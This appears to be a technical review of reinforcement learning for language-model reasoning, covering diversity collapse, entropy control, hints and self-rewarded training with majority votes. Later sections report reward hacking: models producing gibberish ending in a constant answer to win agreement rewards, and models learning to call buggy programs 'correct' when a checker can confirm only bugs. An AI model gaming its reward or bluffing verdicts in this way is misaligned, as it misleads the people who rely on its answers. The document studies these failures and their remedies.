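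Small changes at a few positions can still let a model solve a problem that the base model would practically never solve. If a solution depends on 20 decisions and the base model makes each of them correctly 10 per cent of the time, it finds the solution once in 10²⁰ attempts. A trained model that makes each one correctly 90 per cent of the time finds it in 12 per cent of attempts, even though every token in the solution was already among the base model's likely choices.

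Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling average hides gains on some problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, though a larger number of others stopped being solved. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

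The result of their second experiment is harder to explain by chance. They updated the model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong, which was possible because they gave wrong answers a reward of −1. Such updates make those mistakes less likely. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's, whereas training on problems with more successes lowered it, and the drop grew with the number of successes. They argue that a problem solved once in eight attempts is already practically certain to be solved in 256, so further training on it can only narrow the model. That is an overstatement when the one success was lucky. A problem with a true success rate of one in 1,000 is occasionally solved once in eight attempts, yet its pass@256 is only 23 per cent.

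*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also takes the more optimistic view. It samples many answers from each model to find the limit of what the model can solve, and argues that training can raise this limit if the problems and their order are suitable.

According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), conflicting results often reflect how well the base model already fits the task, and long training can shift a model from common solutions to rare ones. Ordinary RLVR on problems that a model sometimes solves appears mostly to make the solutions it already finds more likely. The model can reach new solutions when training gives weight to problems it nearly always fails. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the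 much larger models and longer training runs at leading laboratories.

### Controlling entropy

An entropy bonus rewards randomness directly, but its strength is hard to set. *STARE* (2026) notes that such bonuses can make entropy swing, that the results depend heavily on the coefficient, and that sampling at a higher temperature only delays the collapse. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of a search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. The fourth loosened the limit on raising the probability of unlikely tokens, but this wasn't enough. The fifth used Clip-Cov, which holds back updates on some of the tokens with the highest covariance in the formula above, and its entropy swung less and less over time.

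Tai and colleagues strengthen the entropy bonus only when they detect a collapse. They then resume training from a version of the model saved before the collapse, with a lower learning rate. The agent continued to improve, but its reported score after the restart was measured with 75 tool calls allowed, which may account for some of the gain.

A bonus for randomness rewards good and bad uncertainty alike. To distinguish them, Yeo and colleagues restarted answers partway through. When the original answer was correct, restarting from a point where the model was confident led to another correct answer 58 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent from an uncertain point. When the original answer was wrong, restarting led to a correct one 7 per cent of the time from a confident point and 16 per cent from an uncertain point. Their method therefore gives more credit to uncertain choices in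 correct answers and penalizes confident choices in wrong answers more heavily.

On the 2024 AIME problems, it raised the smaller base model's average accuracy to 20.2 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for GRPO. It also raised pass@32 from 43 per cent before training to 53 per cent, while GRPO lowered it to 33 per cent. Gains were much smaller for models that had already learned to reason at length.

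### Giving more weight to rare successes

Plyusov and colleagues can't tell during training which correct answers a group has missed, so they use the group's success rate as a guide. Their method, F-GRPO, multiplies all advantages in a group by (1 − success rate)^γ. With γ at 0.5, a group with seven right answers out of eight keeps 35 per cent of its usual weight, and a group with one right answer keeps 94 per cent. Training therefore does less to make common answers even more common. They compared F-GRPO with several alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B, using groups of eight for every method.

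| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| Lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| Entropy bonus | 37.8% | 69.5% |
| Penalty for departing from the base model | 37.2% | 72.0% |
| Extra reward for unlikely correct answers | 37.1% | 69.1% |
| Differential smoothing, which adjusts the rewards of right and wrong answers | 37.7% | 73.8% |
| F-GRPO | 38.6% | 70.3% |

F-GRPO has the best pass@1, and it improved pass@256 in all nine combinations of model and training method tested. But a lower learning rate alone raised pass@256 by 5.1 points, compared with 6.2 for F-GRPO, so much of the narrowing in plain GRPO seems to come from changing the model too fast. F-GRPO only brings pass@256 back to about the base model's 70.5 per cent. Differential smoothing reaches a higher pass@256, with slightly lower pass@1.

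### Bonuses for rare final answers

A model almost never writes the same text twice, so Song and colleagues count final answers rather than whole solutions. In their experiments, a base model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, even over many samples. The simplest version of their method adds a bonus of 1/√N for an answer the model has given N times to that problem, like the count bonuses described earlier.

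The bonus helped the models solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve their test results. Such bonuses are usually used because an action's reward is uncertain, but here one check settles whether an answer is right. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to answers already known to be wrong hurts the model on new problems. Two changes worked better. One subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, answers seen fewer than four times earn a reward and answers seen more than four times incur a penalty. The other penalises repeated answers within the current batch, regardless of what appeared in earlier batches.

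Both versions beat GRPO at nearly every k from 1 to 32, on two models with three training runs each. The penalty for repeats gave the better balance of accuracy and variety at test time. The update trains only the reasoning before the final answer, to stop the models from earning the bonus by putting a new number at the end of an unchanged argument. The method can't distinguish between different arguments that reach the same answer, and it is of little use for tasks such as proofs, which have no short final answer to count.

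### Hints on hard problems

None of these methods can reward a success that never occurs. Adding a hint to the problem can lead to some successes in a group of attempts that would otherwise all fail, but the model won't have the hint when it is used after training. Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints with this in mind. It is given the problem, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and it writes four hints. The first model tries the problem eight times with each valid hint and learns from the most useful group.

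A hint earns more if it produces mixed results and if the correct answers it leads to would also be plausible without it. To measure this, they take the logarithm of each correct answer's probability with the hint and subtract the logarithm of its probability without. If ρ is the average difference and the model succeeds with probability p_h when it has the hint, its success rate without the hint is at least

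p_h · e^(−ρ)

With p_h at 0.5, a ρ of 2 guarantees a success rate of about 7 per cent, and a ρ of 5 guarantees only 0.3 per cent. The training reward uses ρ divided by the length of the answer, so it follows the idea of this bound but not its exact guarantee. The resulting hints were shorter and more general. For one geometry problem, the hint suggested expressing a point through a parameter and then eliminating the parameter, whereas the hint produced without the penalty for reliance set up the equations.

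| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| One answer per group from a stronger model | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| Learned hints, no penalty for reliance | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| Learned hints with the penalty | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Copying complete answers from a stronger model made the smaller model worse than before training, probably because those answers were too unlike its own. With hints, the model still wrote its own answers, but each training step took 3.8 times as long as with GRPO for the smaller model and 2.6 times as long for the larger. The comparison used equal numbers of steps, so GRPO might have closed some of the gap if given the same amount of computation. It also measured only average accuracy, which doesn't show whether hints preserve variety.

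### Enriched sampling and its correction

Giving a model hints is one form of *enriched sampling*, in which the model trains on answers from a policy that succeeds more often than its own. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) shows that this implicitly multiplies each answer's reward by q/π, where q is the probability that the enriched policy gives the answer and π is the probability that the model does.

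In one example, two answers are equally correct. The model gives the first with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.04, while the enriched policy gives them with probabilities 0.10 and 0.02. The answers' effective rewards are therefore 10 and 1/2, so training favours the first by a factor of 20. This helps if enrichment brings out good solutions that the model rarely finds, but does harm if enrichment favours a familiar, inferior kind of solution. In a simulation where the enriched policy preferred answers worth 0.5 to answers worth 1, training without correction got stuck at 0.5.

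Importance sampling removes the distortion by multiplying each answer's contribution by π/q, but it makes learning erratic. If an answer has a probability of 0.02 under the enriched policy, 85 per cent of groups of eight don't contain it. When it does appear, a single copy gives it about six times the weight it should have on average. In long answers, the product of the ratios for individual tokens can become too large or too small for the computer to represent reliably. Kim and Barke reduce this problem by correcting in stages as the answers are written, dropping some partial answers and duplicating others.

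They then trained a small model on problems it seldom solved. Without enrichment, it collapsed onto the few problems where its successes were concentrated. Enrichment exposed it to a wider range of successes and delayed or prevented the collapse, with or without the correction. They don't claim that either version is generally better than ordinary training.

### Searching over parameters

Ba and colleagues explore by varying the model's parameters instead of its answers. Their method, *evolution strategies*, adds random noise to the parameters to make 32 slightly different copies of the model, scores each copy's answers, and moves the model towards the copies that did best. Because the copies differ in what they can solve, together they are more likely to find a correct answer than one model with the same average success rate. With about the same amount of computing, GRPO improved pass@1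 more than evolution strategies did, but evolution strategies had higher average pass@16 and pass@32 than both GRPO and the base model.

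## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

In RLVR, the model produces its own training data, but a checker with access to the correct answers still scores its outputs. Answer keys are expensive and may not exist for the hardest problems, so since 2025 researchers have also trained models on rewards computed from the models' own outputs. An error can then persist even if the model keeps trying the right answer, because the reward contains the same error.

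### Votes and confidence as rewards

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used majority votes to set rewards. In this method, short for test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on the test questions, without their answers, before it takes the test. The model writes 64 solutions to each question. A program extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as correct. Solutions with this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 solutions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same reward to ordinary training sets.

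Other methods reward confidence within a single solution, such as a high probability for the whole text or low entropy at each token.

### One step at 60/40 and at 40/60

Suppose a problem has two possible final answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. It samples three solutions and rewards those that agree with the majority. A right answer earns the reward unless the other two are both wrong, and a wrong answer earns it unless the other two are both right. The right answer's chance of a reward is therefore higher by p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1. As Ding (2026) shows in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, a plain policy gradient then changes the log-odds of the right answer, on average, in proportion to

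p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

| | Right answer starts at 60% | Right answer starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the vote picks the right answer | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| Chance that a right answer earns the reward | 84% | 64% |
| Chance that a wrong answer earns the reward | 64% | 84% |
| Average change in log-odds, step size 1 | +0.048 | −0.048 |
| Probability of the right answer afterwards | 61.1% | 38.9% |

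If nothing else changes the model, repeated training steps move its accuracy towards 100 per cent on the first problem and towards 0 on the second. Both are stable fixed points, like the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because it only makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most likely answer. With 64 samples, the vote picks that answer about 95 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

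On the second problem, the model still gives the right answer in four of ten attempts, but those attempts receive less reward on average than the wrong ones.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if the majority never changes and every update strengthens it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result. He, Zuo and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

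### Why accuracy rises at first

Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME problems from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent, close to the result of training on the same problems with their true answers. But its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

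If training only moved the model's answers to each problem towards the initial majority answer, the final accuracy could not exceed that of the initial majority votes. But on one set of competition problems, a smaller model ended more than 20 percentage points above that limit. Training on some problems must therefore have improved answers to others.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) examines how a model can improve even when some of the majority answers it is rewarded for matching are wrong. Each update combines the gradients of many problems, and a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch analysed, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. The combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82 per cent of them, because the errors pointed in unrelated directions and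 largely cancelled, while the correct signals shared a direction.

They then deliberately corrupted the true labels. Flipping 30 per cent of the rewards at random left the average direction of the update intact. Flipping 20 per cent by a shared rule, which favoured short wrong solutions and penalised long right ones, reduced the update's cosine similarity with the true update to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. At 31 per cent, the similarity was negative. Whether errors repeat across problems therefore matters more than how many there are.

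Even so, true labels worked better. After 20 training steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with self-generated labels and to 84.5 per cent with true labels.

### How training collapses later

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, accuracy on other problems rose about as fast as it did in training with true labels. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model's reward for agreement jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model was writing incoherent text followed by the final answer 1, whatever the problem. That policy earns the highest possible reward because all its answers agree. The text before the answer had become nearly random, so this wasn't ordinary entropy collapse.

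*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that correctly calculated the sugar needed for a solution as 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and received full reward both times.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with five different rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Even with their most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of a whole solution made solutions too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Ten tokens at 90 per cent each have a joint probability of 35 per cent, and a hundred have 0.003 per cent. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

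Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked performance on each problem through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6 per cent of problems were solvable at first but became less so, and only 0.7 per cent went from unsolved to solved. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8 per cent of MATH-500 problems, although its average accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8 per cent.

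Wilson and colleagues had better results on hard problems that were not in the training set. The majority answer became right on 13 of the 66 problems where it had been wrong, and it seldom changed from right to wrong. But they measured this after only 20 steps, whereas Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the problems they tracked. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when a model trains repeatedly on the same problems.

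### Why many problems can collapse together

The number of training problems also matters. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The calculation for a single problem can't explain this, because in it the model converges on the majority answer to each problem regardless of how many others there are.

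Ding attributes the difference to shared parameters. In his model, each problem has two answers, A and B. The log-odds between them are the sum of a part specific to that problem and λ times a shared part, which favours the same answer on every problem. In a language model, the shared part might be a general preference for some number. With N problems, each problem's specific part receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared part receives a signal from all of them.

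Suppose the model answers A with probability 60 per cent on half the problems and 40 per cent on the other half. The two halves push the shared part by +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If chance then shifts the shared part slightly towards A, the probabilities might become 62 and 42 per cent. The pushes are now +0.057 and −0.039, so the shared part moves further towards A. If the probabilities had started at 95 and 5 per cent, the same shift in log-odds would have produced pushes of +0.040 and −0.046, and the shared part would have moved back. A small shift grows when the model gives its preferred answer less than about 79 per cent of the time, and shrinks when it gives that answer more often.

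The outcome depends on which process is faster. Each problem becomes more certain as it trains, which eventually stops the shared bias from growing, but this takes longer when there are more problems. The shared bias grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely when

λ² N ln(F_max/F)

exceeded about 2.6, where F is the size of the initial push, here 0.048, and F_max is the largest possible push, 0.096. With λ at 0.1, the threshold is roughly 370 problems. With λ at 0.2, it is roughly 90. A single problem has no others to drag along, so it simply settles on its own majority.

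Ding also derives a critical weight for a bonus meant to prevent the collapse. Above this weight, the bonus stops a small shared bias from growing. The critical weight is 0.46 when the model splits its answers 60/40 on some problems and 40/60 on others, and it is at most 1/2 at any level of confidence. The bonus rewards the entropy of the answers pooled across a batch, not the entropy of the answers to each problem, so the model can be certain about every problem and still earn the full bonus if half its answers are A and half are B. The limit of 1/2 applies only to this bonus in the two-answer model, and is not a limit on how many wrong labels training can tolerate.

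Ding tested the theory in simulations and on a small transformer that had to decide whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. The transformer collapsed more often when it trained on more problems. A version designed so that it could not favour one answer on every problem collapsed only after Ding added a shared bias back. The bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy in the simulations. It also kept the transformer's two answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another shared pattern unrelated to the sums.

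Measurements taken before training ranked the transformer's runs fairly well by their risk of collapse but underestimated how often they would collapse. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so shared bias remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the threshold that He and colleagues found. Wilson and colleagues found that over nine steps of training on a real language model, the label errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, which is consistent with that explanation.

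### When a noisy checker still teaches

A majority vote is one example of an unreliable checker. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when learning survives a checker's errors. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Let J be the first rate minus the second, b the probability of a wrong answer, and σ the standard deviation of the reward. In their model of GRPO with step size η,

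db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)²

If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and the checker's errors only slow this down. A checker that accepts 70 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.3, the difference between the two rates. When half the answers are wrong, the model learns about 30 per cent as fast with this checker as with a perfect one. If J is zero, the model has no tendency to improve or get worse. If J is negative, wrong answers eventually replace right ones. Rad and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial checking errors. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

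In the two-answer example, J is 0.84 − 0.64 = 0.2 at 60/40 and −0.2 at 40/60. The vote changes as the model changes, unlike a fixed checker, so J moves towards 1 from 60/40 and towards −1 from 40/60.

A checker can score most answers correctly and still have a negative J. On the AIME problems, Zuo and colleagues found that the vote initially chose the right label only 37 per cent of the time, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the label and correctly received 0. But suppose 5 per cent of answers to a problem are right, 17 per cent share one wrong answer and the rest are scattered. The shared wrong answer then becomes the label. The vote scores 78 per cent of the answers correctly, but it rejects every right one and accepts 17 of every 95 wrong ones, so J is about −0.18. On such a problem, the right answer can become more likely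 only if training on other problems helps.

An average J can also hide a checker error that the model later learns to exploit. If a checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers, all wrong answers of one rare kind and no other wrong answers, J is positive at first. But the rare kind gets a higher average reward than right answers, so it eventually replaces them. The condition therefore has to hold throughout training, as the mix of wrong answers changes.

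Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a checker that can confirm only one of two verdicts. A test can prove that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. Suppose a model always earns 1 for answering "correct", but earns 1 for answering "buggy" only if it supplies an input that makes the program fail. One of their models found such an input in 73.5 per cent of its attempts. At that rate, calling a buggy program "buggy" earns 0.735 on average, while calling it "correct" earns 1. J is therefore −0.265, and training favours calling the program correct.

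A larger reward for confirmed bugs can reverse a model's tendency to call buggy programs correct, but too large a reward makes it call correct programs buggy. When the expected reward for reporting a bug was three times that for answering "correct", two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

Real checking also has a different effect from random rewards with the same initial average. On a similar task with logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov set the expected reward for the honest verdict 5 per cent below the expected reward for the bluff. All four runs with real checks dipped and then recovered, because the model's proofs improved and earned higher rewards, while all four runs with random rewards collapsed.

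### Comparing the remedies

Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at almost the same training step on every test set, so about 170 problems with known answers, 1 per cent of the DAPO dataset, were enough to choose when to stop. Early stopping preserves the gains already made but doesn't add to them.

A frozen labeller prevents the model from changing its own targets. Shafayat and colleagues took majority answers from the original model once and trained against that fixed list. Giving the same answer to every problem no longer earned a high reward, and training stayed stable, with results comparable to those of self-training. But if the wrong answer starts with a 60/40 majority on a problem, it remains the label throughout training. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but reproduced much less of the update that true labels would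 have given.

Training on easier problems also delayed collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO problems on which the model's initial answers agreed most, which they could select without an answer key. The model didn't collapse in three passes through these problems, and it did about as well as one trained with true labels on all of DAPO.

Lin and colleagues instead track how often a problem's majority answer changes. They reduce the reward while the majority is unstable, give a small reward to common minority answers, and often skip problems where one answer has become dominant after competing with others. For Llama-3.2-3B, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent. The method has no way to separate right minority answers from wrong ones, so it rewards some wrong ones too.

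Verified answers can correct the reward itself. Suppose an answer key scores a fraction f of the groups for the 40/60 problem, and the vote scores the rest. With a plain policy gradient, the average J is f − 0.2(1 − f), which is positive once f exceeds 1/6. If the right answer's share has already fallen to 10 per cent, the vote's J is −0.8, and f must exceed 4/9 for the average to be positive. Correcting the reward therefore takes fewer verified answers early in training.

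A program can supply some of this information when checking a solution is easier than finding one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check solutions before the vote, which raised a small model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 45.9 to 48.8 per cent. He and colleagues had models judge their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, where checking a sum is much easier than finding it. The judgements became less accurate around step 200 as the model exploited their mistakes. Their accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising.

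More exploration alone doesn't fix the reward. Sampling the 40/60 problem at a temperature of 2 would raise the right answer's share to 45 per cent, but the vote would still favour the wrong one, with a J of −0.1. Choosing between the two answers at random would bring J to 0, and the model would then learn nothing from the votes. Exploration could correct the robot's estimates because the footbridge gave 11 points regardless of them. The language model already samples the right answer often, and extra samples help only if something other than its own vote scores them.
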